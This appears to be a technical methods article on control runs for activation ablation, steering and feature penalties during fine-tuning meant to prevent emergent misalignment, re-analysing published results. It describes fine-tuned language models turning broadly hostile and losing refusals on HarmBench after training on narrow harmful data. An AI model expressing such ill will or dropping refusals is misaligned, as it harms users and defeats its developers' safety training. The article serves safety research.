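# Control conditions for activation ablation and steering applied during fine-tuning

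## What is done to a model's activations during fine-tuning, and what a control must rule out

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training in which a developer trains a finished language model on examples of a particular job. The model can also learn traits that the job doesn't require. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may afterwards give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. To prevent such side effects, some researchers delete, add or penalise an internal quantity during training. They believe this quantity carries the unwanted trait, and hope the model learns the job without the trait. If the trait then turns out weaker, they may have picked the right quantity, but other explanations fit the same result. Researchers can separate these explanations with a control run, a fine-tuning run that copies the treated one except for the one ingredient under test.

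### Weights, activations and directions

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes fine-tuning as starting from the model's existing weights and following the gradient to raise the probability of each target token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability. Loss on held-out examples is one measure of task fit, or how well the model has learned the task it was trained on.

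Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, so most of the experiments here use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced by Hu and colleagues. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction BA, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

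While a model runs, each token has a vector of several thousand numbers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value h at one layer and token is an activation. A direction is a vector v in the same space. If v has length one, the dot product h·v measures how far the activation extends along it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states the idea behind the interventions, which is that personality traits correspond to linear directions in the residual stream. The target direction is the vector that an experimenter believes carries the unwanted trait.

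### Deleting, adding, penalising

Ablation replaces an activation h with h − (h·v)v, where v is the direction to remove. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so later layers receive no component along v. The formula requires v to have length one. With v = (2, 0), it would subtract 12 from the first coordinate and leave −9, which reverses and enlarges the component instead of removing it.

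Ablation during fine-tuning applies this projection on every training forward pass. By the chain rule, if g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the projected activation, the gradient with respect to the original activation is g − (g·v)v, which has no component along the target direction v. The loss therefore provides no gradient, through that point in the network, for writing along v. Weight updates can still change the component along v incidentally, and layers after the last projected one can still write along v.

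Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, did this in a band of late layers while training the open model Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. They name concept ablation fine-tuning as the nearest earlier method. By their account, it finds directions with interpretability tools (principal components of the activations, or features from a sparse autoencoder), projects them out during fine-tuning, and evaluates the model without the projection. They report that it cut misalignment after insecure-code training roughly tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B. These reductions are large, but their size alone does not rule out any of the rival explanations set out below.

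Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Preventative steering adds the vector for the *unwanted* trait during training so that the weights learn less of that trait. Suppose that fitting the data takes 5 units of activation along v, and that the model starts at 0. If the experimenter adds 4, the weights need to learn only 1, and that 1 remains when steering is removed at evaluation. The sign of α matters because subtracting 4 would leave the weights to learn 9. The example assumes that fitting the data takes a fixed amount of activation along a single direction, which may not be true in real training. Unlike ablation, steering leaves the gradient's component along v intact, but the gradient is computed at a shifted point.

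A penalty leaves the activations alone and changes the loss. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, the quantities under penalty come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. The total loss is

L = L_task + λ · mean[ Σ max(0, z − z₀)² ],

where z is a chosen feature's value in the model under training, z₀ its value in a frozen copy of the starting model on the same input, and λ the strength. The term is zero unless training raises the feature above its starting value. For features that fall as the model becomes misaligned, the two values swap places. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose 20 such features in the twentieth layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They looked for features that shifted in a misaligned version of the model, then kept those that produced misaligned answers when they steered the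 original model toward them and reduced such answers when they steered the misaligned model away.

The projection or added vector is removed before evaluation, and the penalty was never part of the forward pass, so any remaining difference between a treated run and an untreated run (the same fine-tuning on the same data with no intervention) must lie in the weights. The more common experiment ablates a direction in a finished model and observes its behaviour. For example, in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), both arms share the same weights and implementation and differ only in whether the ablation is switched on. Intervening during training gives a less clean comparison because it produces two models with separate training histories, which can differ in how much they learned, how far their weights moved and what they forgot. Removing the projection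 also disturbs the model, because the later layers adapted to activations without the component along v and then receive it again at evaluation.

### Where the target direction comes from

The usual recipe yields a persona vector. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) goes through it step by step. Prompt a model to answer a set of questions in character, say as an evil assistant, and keep the answers that a second model judges to show the trait. Collect answers without the trait in the same way. Run the model to be treated on both sets, average its activations over all response tokens at each layer, and subtract:

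v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it).

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compute their "evil" vector this way and add it at α = 5. Their α multiplies the unnormalised difference, so it can't be compared directly with an α that multiplies a unit vector. Drake and Eberstadt instead derive their vector from the behaviour of models that fine-tuning has already misaligned, subtracting the mean activation on aligned answers from the mean on misaligned ones.

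A difference of means picks up everything that differs between the two sets of answers, including tone and vocabulary, along with the general shape of the activation space. Drake and Eberstadt found that this shape can greatly affect how similar two directions appear. Their directions from models trained on risky financial advice and on dangerous sports advice had a cosine similarity of 0.57, where 1 would mean the same direction, but this fell to 0.04 when they rescaled the space to even out its variance. The target direction also changed when they repeated the fine-tuning with a different random seed. For insecure code, the resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another. The target direction is therefore an estimate, and a good part of it may have little to do with the trait.

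### Emergent misalignment and how to count it

The usual test bed is emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues first found it using 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. According to Drake and Eberstadt, they reported misaligned behaviour in roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and about 50% for GPT-4.1. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later work that found the same effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice, in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and with a single rank-one adapter. The paper also distinguishes these models from jailbroken ones, since they may still refuse plainly harmful requests.

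The phenomenon suits these experiments because the task is distinct from the side effect. Fine-tuning trains the model to give bad medical advice, and the model also starts to express ill will toward humanity, which nobody intended. Ustaomeroglu and Qu point out that this is a hard test, since the treated model has to keep one kind of bad behaviour and drop another.

To measure the side effect, experimenters ask the model open-ended questions, usually eight from the original work, and sample many answers to each. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human interests and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The rate is the number of misaligned answers divided by a total, and one must specify which answers that total includes.

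Suppose an untreated run gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are coherent, and 90 of those are misaligned. In a treated run, the treatment damages the model, so only 400 of 1,000 answers are coherent, and 40 of those are misaligned. The misalignment rate among all answers drops from 9% to 4%, so the treatment seems to have removed more than half of the misalignment, even though the rate among coherent answers is 10% in both runs.

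The choice of denominator also affects real results. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the same 400 answers gave a misalignment rate of 6.6% among coherent answers and 4.8% among all answers. They prefer the larger denominator as the conservative choice, which is fair when the claim is that misalignment exists. When the claim is that a treatment *reduced* misalignment, the larger denominator biases the result in the treatment's favour. Counting only coherent answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the damage might fall mainly on answers that would otherwise have been misaligned. In either case, the share of coherent answers needs to be reported with the rate. Many models trained on code also answer ordinary questions with code. In one series of Drake and Eberstadt's runs, the share of answers in prose fell from about 80% to 12% as the adapter's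 rank rose, so they also report rates within coherent prose.

### Rival explanations of a drop

An intervention during fine-tuning may reduce misalignment only because the model learned less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets and found that in most cases misalignment grew as the training loss fell. They then varied the learning-rate schedule on one dataset, looking for a run with both lower loss and better alignment than another, and found only small gaps, which shrank as they sampled more answers. If misalignment depends this closely on loss, any intervention that slows learning will appear to prevent misalignment. They tested only a modest sample of the ways to train a model, but the pattern is common enough that readers can conclude very little from a drop in misalignment reported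 without a measure of task fit.

A model can fit its training data well and still suffer capability loss, a decline in coherence or in unrelated skills. The treated model should be compared with both the starting model and an untreated run, because fine-tuning itself does harm. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, incoherent answers rose from about 1% before training to between 11% and 23% after untreated training on harmful data. A single capability score also cannot rule out side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, object that earlier validations of preventative steering relied on capability alone, measured by a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They found that the method still changed models' refusal behavior, by an amount that depended on the trait.

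Any perturbation might also have produced the same effect. Perturbing a network during training is a common way to regularise it, and a random vector perturbs it too. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* tests for a similar problem in finished models by also ablating a direction that had failed validation. If behaviour still changed, the procedure would be having a generic effect. A control of this kind has to be strong enough to affect the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) checks this well for a finished model, showing that ablating a random direction changed the wording of most answers but left the behaviour in question almost unchanged.

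The treatment may also have worked only by keeping the model close to where it started. The starting model was aligned, so a model that changes little during fine-tuning will stay aligned. Two standard penalties have this effect without using a target direction. The KL penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the starting model, and L2-SP penalizes the squared distance between the current and starting weights. This concern applies most to *BLOCK-EM*, because its penalty is itself a measure of distance from the starting model.

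Changing the training data might work as well as intervening on the activations. Kaczér and colleagues mix harmless instruction-following examples into the harmful set, or use inoculation prompting, which puts an instruction to be evil into the prompt during training and leaves it out afterwards. If either works equally well, the target direction could still be the cause of the steered run's improvement, but the experimenter no longer has a case for intervening on the activations.

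The two runs may also differ by chance. Drake and Eberstadt trained several copies of an insecure-code model, changing only the training seed. One copy gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to estimate a direction from. If that copy had been a treated run, the treatment would have looked highly effective. Sampling more answers from one model reduces uncertainty about that model, but not about models trained with other seeds.

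| Rival explanation | Control that tests it | Result that favours the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned less | An untreated run with the same task fit as the treated run | The untreated run is no more misaligned |
| The intervention damaged the model | Coherence, unrelated skills and refusals in the starting model, the untreated run and the treated run; misalignment rates over both denominators | The drop vanishes among coherent answers, or comes only with capability loss |
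| Any perturbation would do | The same intervention with a random or unrelated direction, size-matched | The control run improves as much |
| The model stayed closer to its starting point | A run with a KL penalty or L2-SP, at a strength that gives the same task fit | The penalty alone reaches the same rate |
| A change to the data would do as well | A run on filtered, supplemented or reframed data, with no intervention | The data change matches or beats the treatment |
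| The runs differ by chance | Several training seeds for every condition | The spread between seeds covers the gap between conditions |

In all of these, the control run should match the treated run in data, learning rate, number of steps and adapter rank, and differ only in the one thing under test. Rank is easy to overlook. In Drake and Eberstadt's untreated runs on insecure code, raising the rank from 1 to 64 reduced the share of misaligned answers from 10.4% to 1.3%, a larger change than many treatments produce.

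How much the rival explanations matter depends on the goal. If a random vector also works, a company that only needs a better-behaved model can use it and doesn't need to find a special one. But the same result refutes a claim to have located the mechanism of misalignment.

Even if a treatment that targets one direction passes every row of the table, it shows only that the model relied on that direction. The model might have managed without it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives a toy example in which an activation holds the same fact twice, as h = (y, y). Deleting the first coordinate impairs a model that had been reading it, although the fact is still present in the second. During fine-tuning, the model can learn to use the second copy at any point in the run, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu did see misalignment return when they trained for longer.

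## Comparing conditions at equal task fit and equal capability loss

Fine-tuning on harmful data with a learning rate of zero causes no emergent misalignment, because it doesn't change the model. A method that only weakens fine-tuning produces a model between this unchanged one and one fine-tuned without the method, with less misalignment and less task fit than the latter. To rule out that a method only weakens fine-tuning, an experimenter has to compare models that learned the task equally well. The models should also have lost equally little capability elsewhere, since a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph can't express much misalignment.

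### Why a run that learned less also misgeneralises less

The same weight updates produce both the task behaviour and the side effect. An update that makes a harmful answer to a medical question more likely also changes how the model processes other prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found that they shifted in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated evaluation prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more alike where the two kinds of prompt had overlapped before training. A smaller update should then produce less of both behaviours, which fits the link they saw between training loss and misalignment in most runs.

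Their search for pairs of runs in which one has both lower loss and better alignment than the other can also be used to test an intervention. A treatment that does more than slow learning should produce pairs in which the treated run is better on both measures. However, the largest gap among many pairs is partly due to chance, so it overstates the benefit.

Late in training, misalignment can increase while task fit barely changes. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and tested checkpoints for skill at writing insecure code and for broad alignment. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had on average gained 93% of the skill by the last checkpoint before misalignment was detectable. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had gained all of it by step 8 of 40. Two runs can therefore have the same task score even though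 one trained five times as long and only that one is misaligned. If conditions are matched only on task score, an intervention that acts like a shorter run would pass the comparison.

### Choosing the measures and drawing the curve

Held-out loss guards against this better because it usually keeps changing after a task score has levelled off. The experimenter must compute it with the intervention removed. During preventative steering, the added vector supplies part of the activation needed to fit the data, so a low training loss is weak evidence of what the weights have learned. In the earlier example, where fitting the data required 5 units of activation and the experimenter supplied 4, the loss with steering on would look perfect although the weights had learned only 1.

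Judged behaviour on held-out questions from the task is closer to what a user cares about. It is easiest to read as a share of what the untreated run gained over the starting model:

retained fit = (F_treated − F_start) / (F_untreated − F_start).

This measure is flawed when the training data are harmful. The task is then to give bad advice, so the score falls both when a treatment improves the model's behaviour everywhere and when it stops the model from learning. Held-out loss is less affected because it also reflects the format, length and vocabulary of the training answers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report the loss on the training data and the share of held-out prompts on which the model gives the wrong advice it was trained to give.

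A capability comparison needs at least a measure of coherence, a test of unrelated skills and some measure of refusals. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the usual evaluations can mistake capability loss for misalignment. They scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, across 8 models and 13 datasets, and found models with similar overall rates but very different profiles. A treated run and a control run with the same overall misalignment rate may therefore still misbehave in different ways.

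The experimenter then trains with each method at several strengths and plots misalignment against task fit. Each method produces a trade-off curve that starts at the untreated run and moves toward the model before fine-tuning as the strength rises. One method beats another if its curve shows less misalignment at the same fit. If two curves coincide, these measures don't distinguish the methods, even though their best single points may look different. The untreated condition also needs a curve, which the experimenter can get by lowering the learning rate or using earlier checkpoints.

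Before looking at the curves, the experimenter should fix the level of task fit at which to compare conditions (say, 90% retained) and a cap on capability loss. Curves often cross, so someone who picks the level afterwards can choose one where the favoured method looks best. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used such a cap when they ranked features for *BLOCK-EM*. They raised the steering strength on each feature and recorded the strongest effect that kept incoherent answers within a limit, such as 10%.

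Their results also show why a cap matters. On financial advice, a penalty of λ = 100,000 reduced misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. When they froze the layers above the penalised one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed close to its original level. The two final misalignment rates are practically the same, so only the coherence scores show that the second version is better.

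Ustaomeroglu and Qu run a sweep comparing *BLOCK-EM* with a KL penalty, inoculation prompting, preventative steering and steering at test time. They plot the reduction in misalignment against the change in task behaviour, and *BLOCK-EM* removes more misalignment than the others at comparable task behaviour. This is the right form of comparison, but the plot averages over six training domains, so it can't show whether *BLOCK-EM* does better in each, and it omits coherence.

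### Why adjusting for fit afterwards doesn't work

Conditioning on task fit can make the treatment appear to have an effect on misalignment when it has none, because fit is itself an outcome of the treatment. An experimenter conditions on fit by training one treated and one untreated run per seed to save compute, then regressing misalignment on treatment and fit together. Comparing only treated and untreated runs that happened to reach the same fit also conditions on it.

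Suppose training seeds come in three equally common kinds, and the kinds that lead to a better fit on the narrow task also lead to less misalignment on other prompts. Without treatment, the three kinds reach a fit of 60, 70 and 80, with misalignment of 20%, 15% and 10% respectively. Now suppose the treatment lowers every run's fit by 10 points and has no effect on misalignment.

| Kind of seed | Untreated: fit, misalignment | Treated: fit, misalignment |
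|---|---|---|
| Poor fit, broad spread | 60, 20% | 50, 20% |
| Middling | 70, 15% | 60, 15% |
| Good fit, little spread | 80, 10% | 70, 10% |

Average misalignment is 15% in both conditions. But at a fit of 70, the untreated run has 15% misalignment and the treated run has 10%. At a fit of 60, the figures are 20% and 15%. Adjusting for fit makes the treatment appear to reduce misalignment by 5 points, when it only impeded learning. The adjustment compares treated runs that reached 70 because of lucky seeds with untreated runs that reached it with ordinary seeds.

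Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the same bias with a civic education class meant to raise voter turnout. If researchers compare only students whose political interest is low after the class, the treated group consists of those whom even the class failed to interest. The untreated group still includes students whom it would have won over. The class can then appear to reduce turnout. In their formula, with a single hidden cause u that raises the outcome by γ per unit, and with x the variable held fixed,

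apparent effect = true effect + γ · (mean u of the treated at x − mean u of the untreated at x).

In the table above, let u count the steps from the worst kind of seed to the best. Each step lowers misalignment by 5 points, so γ = −5. At any shared fit, u is one step higher in the treated runs, so the bias is −5. Randomly assigning the treatment would make the bracket zero, but conditioning on something the treatment has changed can make it nonzero again. The bias can take either sign and any size, and it usually can't be subtracted because u is usually unmeasured.

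The mistake is common even among trained experimenters. Montgomery and colleagues found it in 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. Econometricians call such a variable a "bad control", and *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) provides graphical tools for dealing with the problem. In fine-tuning experiments, researchers also make this mistake when they discard runs that failed to learn. Counting misalignment only among coherent answers is a mild version, since the treatment changes which answers are coherent.

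Matching by design avoids the problem because the experimenter chooses a strength before training, and no seed can influence that choice. In the example, the treated procedure has an average fit of 60. The experimenter lowers the untreated procedure's learning rate until its average fit over all seeds is also 60, then compares average misalignment over all seeds. If misalignment averages 12% in the slower untreated runs and 15% in the treated runs, the treatment is worse than training less. It is best to find the matching strengths on a few pilot seeds, then train fresh seeds at those strengths and keep every run. This comparison estimates the difference between two whole procedures that teach the task equally well. It does not isolate the effect the treatment would have if it left learning untouched, but the difference between procedures is more useful for deciding whether to use the treatment.

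### Five defences on four harmful datasets

The broadest published comparison of this kind comes from Kaczér and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, using 5,400 examples of each and a rank-32 adapter. They tested five defences:

- a KL penalty
- LDIFS, a penalty on the squared distance between the current and starting models' activations at every fifth layer
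- preventative steering with an "evil" vector
- inoculation prompting
- adding harmless instruction-following data, either at random or selected by how much better an aligned model predicts the answers than misaligned models do

They measured general misalignment on 24 question prompts unrelated to the training data, and task fit on 30 held-out questions from the training domain. Both measures are the percentage of all answers that were misaligned, and each number comes from a single training run. In the 7B results below, the first number is general misalignment, which should be low, and the second is in-domain misalignment, the measure of task fit, which should stay near the untreated value.

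| Condition | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 4.01 / 51.60 | 25.29 / 22.73 | 19.75 / 51.73 | 26.25 / 16.83 |
| Steering, α = 5 | 0.08 / 51.28 | 1.00 / 3.93 | 0.17 / 29.67 | 1.75 / 6.17 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.38 / 25.69 | 2.21 / 8.73 | 1.58 / 35.77 | 2.04 / 6.57 |
| LDIFS, λ = 1 | 3.64 / 52.98 | 26.75 / 22.03 | 20.21 / 51.27 | 24.42 / 17.70 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.92 / 53.17 | 16.46 / 18.07 | 9.75 / 52.47 | 17.88 / 14.67 |
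| Random added data, 5% | 0.58 / 51.69 | 2.33 / 21.20 | 4.42 / 52.00 | 1.38 / 17.23 |
| Selected added data, 5% | 0.30 / 52.80 | 0.79 / 21.73 | 1.48 / 52.35 | 1.26 / 18.23 |

On medical data, steering has the lowest rate of general misalignment, at 0.17% against 1.58% for the KL penalty and 1.48% for selected added data. But the steered model also gives far fewer bad medical answers than the untreated one, 29.67% against 51.73%. Measured from the starting model's 0.23%, steering retained 57% of the task fit, while selected added data retained all of it. On legal advice, the steered model kept only about a sixth of the in-domain behaviour, so the drop in general misalignment from 25.29% to 1.00% is weak evidence that steering did more than reduce learning.

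Code is the one dataset where the main results compare steering with the untreated run at nearly equal fit. With steering, general misalignment falls from 4.01% to 0.08%, while in-domain misalignment barely changes, from 51.60% to 51.28%. Incoherent answers to general questions also fall, from 18.99% to 3.42%. This favors steering, but nearly every method scores between 50% and 54% in-domain on code, which suggests a ceiling that would hide differences in how far the models had trained. A weaker KL penalty (λ = 0.03) also does almost as well as steering, with 0.54% general and 50.23% in-domain misalignment. A model that Kaczér and colleagues trained on *secure* code still gave 1.34% misaligned answers. Steering went below that figure, so it removed some misalignment that did not come from the harmful content of the data.

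### Reading the strength sweeps at equal fit

The table sets the methods side by side at strengths chosen by different rules. For steering, Kaczér and colleagues took α = 5 because it gave the strongest and most consistent reduction. For the KL penalty they took a value that cut misalignment by over 90% and left some in-domain behaviour in place. They also published the full sweeps, however, and these allow a fairer comparison. On medical data there are settings of three methods that reach almost the same in-domain rate as the untreated run:

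| Medical data, 7B | General misalignment | General incoherence | In-domain misalignment, all answers | In-domain misalignment, coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 19.75 | 11.21 | 51.73 | 76 |
| Steering, α = 1 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 52.57 | 57 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.03 | 10.25 | 2.88 | 52.53 | 66 |
| Selected added data, 5% | 1.48 | 10.62 | 52.35 | 77 |

Steering and the KL penalty match here on in-domain misalignment and general coherence, but steering results in a quarter as much general misalignment. So on medical data, the evil vector has an effect that a general restraint on the outputs does not have. Steering also need not reduce task fit on this dataset, though the choice of α = 5 had made that seem unavoidable.

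The last column, calculated from the published rates, counts bad advice only among coherent answers. The untreated model gave incoherent answers to 32% of the in-domain medical questions, and the steered model to only 8%. Among coherent answers, the steered model gives bad advice 57% of the time and the untreated model 76%, so by this measure the steered model learned less and doesn't reach full task fit. It still does better than the KL penalty, which would reach 57% between its two nearest settings, at a general misalignment of roughly 7% to 8%, about three times the steered model's. The choice between steering and added data depends on what one holds equal. Added data keep more of the task and leave slightly less misalignment than steering, but produce almost four times as many incoherent answers.

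On legal and security advice, steering and the KL penalty have nearly the same curves. On legal data, steering at α = 2 gives 3.38 / 8.93 and the KL penalty at λ = 0.1 gives 2.96 / 9.20. On security data, steering at α = 5 gives 1.75 / 6.17 and the same KL penalty gives 2.04 / 6.57. One run per setting is not enough to tell whether differences this small are real. Kaczér and colleagues report two results for the same KL setting on legal data, 2.21 / 8.73 in the main comparison and 2.96 / 9.20 in the sweep, and these differ by more than the two methods do.

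The loss of fit could be a sign of success, because bad legal advice is a little evil and steering against "evil" ought to reduce it too. The fit measure can't settle this, since it counts the same kind of answer inside and outside the domain, though held-out loss would help. However, added data reduced general misalignment on legal advice to 0.79%, with 21.73% in-domain, so the model could keep the narrow behaviour and lose the broad one. Neither steering nor the KL penalty achieved this at any strength tested.

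The case for steering is harder to assess at 32B. Steering at α = 5 lowers the medical model's scores from 35.42 / 64.33 to 0.38 / 3.20. The steered model gives bad medical advice only 3% of the time after training on thousands of examples of it, so it has hardly learned the task. Legal advice is similar, at 0.58 / 0.87 against 40.83 / 31.33 untreated. Steering again does better on code, with 0.04 / 46.27 against 4.18 / 56.67. Kaczér and colleagues reused the strengths they had chosen for the 7B model, although with an unnormalised vector the same α can steer a different model more or less strongly. At 32B they varied only the amount of added data, not α, so steering can't be compared at equal fit. The best trade-off came from adding harmless prompts that the original model had answered itself. At 20% of the training set, these gave 2.25 / 61.96 on medical data, with 0.40% incoherent answers.

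### Harmless tasks and reinforcement learning

A harmless task avoids the problem with the fit measure because the trait and the task don't overlap. Kaczér and colleagues tested two such tasks, arithmetic with swapped operators and questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Models learned the arithmetic under every defence except the KL penalty. Steered models learned the Faroese task better than untreated ones. Over five seeds, exact-match accuracy was 40.68% without treatment and rose with each increase in α to 48.91% at α = 5, with a spread between seeds of about one point or less.

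An evil persona has no obvious connection to Faroese reading comprehension. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the evil vector may act as a regulariser and prevent overfitting. If it does, regularisation may also explain some of the vector's effect on misalignment, and a vector unrelated to evil might produce that part of the effect too.

Reinforcement learning gave the opposite result. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote four answers to each school maths problem, a second model scored them, and training raised the probability of the better ones. Accuracy on 100 held-out problems, averaged over three seeds, rose from 66.33% before training to 90.66% after it. (On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the figures in an appendix are 64% and 94%.) With the evil vector added during training at α = 1, accuracy was 66.00%, about the same as before training. At α = 5 it was 38.33%. Compared with training without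 these measures, a KL penalty lowered accuracy by only three points, and inoculation prompting and added data did not lower it.

A likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning always supplies the correct text, whatever the vector does to the model's own output. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it wrote while steered, so if the vector spoils them, there is little reward to learn from. The reward did collapse during steered training. The experiment did not measure emergent misalignment, so it is evidence only about task fit, but it shows that a steering strength that does no visible harm in one kind of training may prevent learning in another.

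### When the capability score stays flat

Tang and colleagues show most clearly why a single capability score is not enough. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, and steered preventatively with the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. At each strength they measured the trait, coherence, general knowledge on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and compliance with harmful requests on three tests.

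MMLU reportedly varied by at most 2.1 points within any sweep. The reported range for Llama, 58.0% to 62.9%, is 4.9 points wide, which is consistent with that claim only if it pools the sycophancy and hallucination sweeps. Coherence was flat or rose slightly. The hallucination vector looks harmless on these two measures. Over the same sweep on Llama, the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 61.0% to 22.0%, with a low of 14.5% at a strength of 2.25. On the Qwen models, it fell from 72.3% to 4.4% and from 91.2% to 6.3%.

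Most people would welcome this change, but it was unintended and much larger than the effect on the target, since Llama still hallucinated in 94.6% of cases at full strength. Sycophancy steering changed refusals less and in inconsistent directions. On Llama it raised HarmBench attack success from 8.2% to 11.9%. On Qwen2.5-14B it raised compliance with unsafe prompts on XSTest from 42% to 59%, while the HarmBench score ended at its starting value. An experimenter who matched conditions on MMLU and coherence would have judged all these models equal.

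The cause of the drop in attack success is unclear. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have eroded refusals, since unsteered Llama complied with 61% of HarmBench requests after that training and 8% after sycophancy training. Tang and colleagues think steering may mostly counteract this erosion. It could do so by weakening the fine-tuning, and trait scores this close to the ceiling can't rule that out, just as a saturated task score couldn't in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. The comparison also lacks refusal scores from before fine-tuning, which would show whether steering restored the original behaviour or made the models refuse more than they originally did. Each point is a single run.

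The three conditions are fine-tuning without steering, fine-tuning with preventative steering, and steering the original model only at inference. None adds a random vector during fine-tuning, so whether the effect is specific to the hallucination vector remains untested.

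## Random, orthogonal and size-matched directions

Replacing the target vector with a random one would show whether the direction mattered in Tang and colleagues' hallucination steering or in Kaczér and colleagues' Faroese result. The comparison is informative only if the random vector disturbs the model about as much as the target vector does, which is easy to arrange for steering but hard for ablation.

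### Drawing a direction and matching a steering vector

Sampling d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and dividing the resulting vector by its length gives a random direction in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely. Sampling each coordinate evenly between −1 and 1 would instead favour directions pointing toward the corners of a cube. The vector should stay fixed for the whole run, as the target direction does, because redrawing it at every step would inject noise, which is a different intervention.

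When the treatment adds αv, the control adds α‖v‖u, where u is a unit vector, so both move every activation by the same distance. Kaczér and colleagues multiply an unnormalised difference of means by an α of 5, so a control for their method has to add a vector five times as long as that difference, not five units long.

When steering is applied at several layers, random vectors can match the treatment's size at each layer but add up to a much smaller total. Suppose the treatment adds a vector of length 1 at each of ten layers, and the ten vectors point almost the same way. Because the residual stream is a running sum, they add up to a length of almost 10. Ten independent random vectors of length 1 would add up to only about √10, or 3.2. Using one random direction at all ten layers mostly removes this mismatch. Applying one random rotation to all ten target vectors removes it exactly, since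 a rotation preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

A random vector of the same length as the target vector moves the activations equally far, but later layers may respond more to one direction than to the other. A second control run can instead match the effect on loss, by lengthening the random vector until it raises the starting model's loss on the training data as much as the target vector does. The two controls test different things, so a report should state whether it matched vector length or the increase in loss.

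A random steering vector of the right length can itself affect training. Drake and Eberstadt added one while training Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, with a fresh draw for each of three training seeds. Misalignment was 15.5% to 19.4% with the random vectors and 21.8% to 26.8% without steering. (Subtracting the target vector increased misalignment.) Random steering therefore removed about a quarter of the misalignment, either by regularising the model or by slowing its learning. An experimenter who compared a successful steering vector only with the unsteered runs would have wrongly attributed that reduction to the vector's direction.

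### How little a random projection removes

Ablating a unit vector v from an activation h removes a component with squared length (h·v)². The target and control directions are both unit vectors already, so matching their lengths does not equalize how much they remove. Ablating one may remove hundreds of times more than ablating the other.

The squares of h's components along any d perpendicular directions add up to ‖h‖². A random direction gets an equal share of this total on average:

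average of (h·u)² over random u = ‖h‖² / d.

In a model with 5,120 dimensions, ablating a random unit direction from an activation of norm 100 removes on average 100² / 5,120, or about 2 units of squared norm. If the activation's projection on the target direction is 20, ablating that direction removes 400 units, about 205 times as much. The target ablation moves the activation a distance of 20, and the random one moves it about 1.4.

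The average over draws holds for any set of activations. If the activations are isotropic, meaning spread evenly in all directions, each draw also removes about 2 units when averaged over tokens. In real models, a few directions account for much of the squared norm, so most random draws remove less than the average and an occasional one removes much more.

Random removal has been used as a control since at least 2021, when *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues) deleted properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and observed how its word predictions changed. The control deleted the same number of random directions. This control, which is still used, matches the rank of the projection (how many dimensions it deletes) but not how much of the activations it removes.

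*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared concept directions with random ones in finished models. For each of 472 pairings of a concept with a model, the experiment ablated the concept's direction and, separately, ten directions drawn uniformly from the sphere, then measured how well activations with and without the concept still separated. The concept direction removed 66.3% of the separation on average, and random directions removed about 1/d of it, where d is the model's width. The median ratio between the two was 2,552. Geometry alone predicts the 1/d share, so most of this ratio comes from the width of the models. At a width of 4,096, for example, dividing 66.3% by 1/4,096 gives about 2,700.

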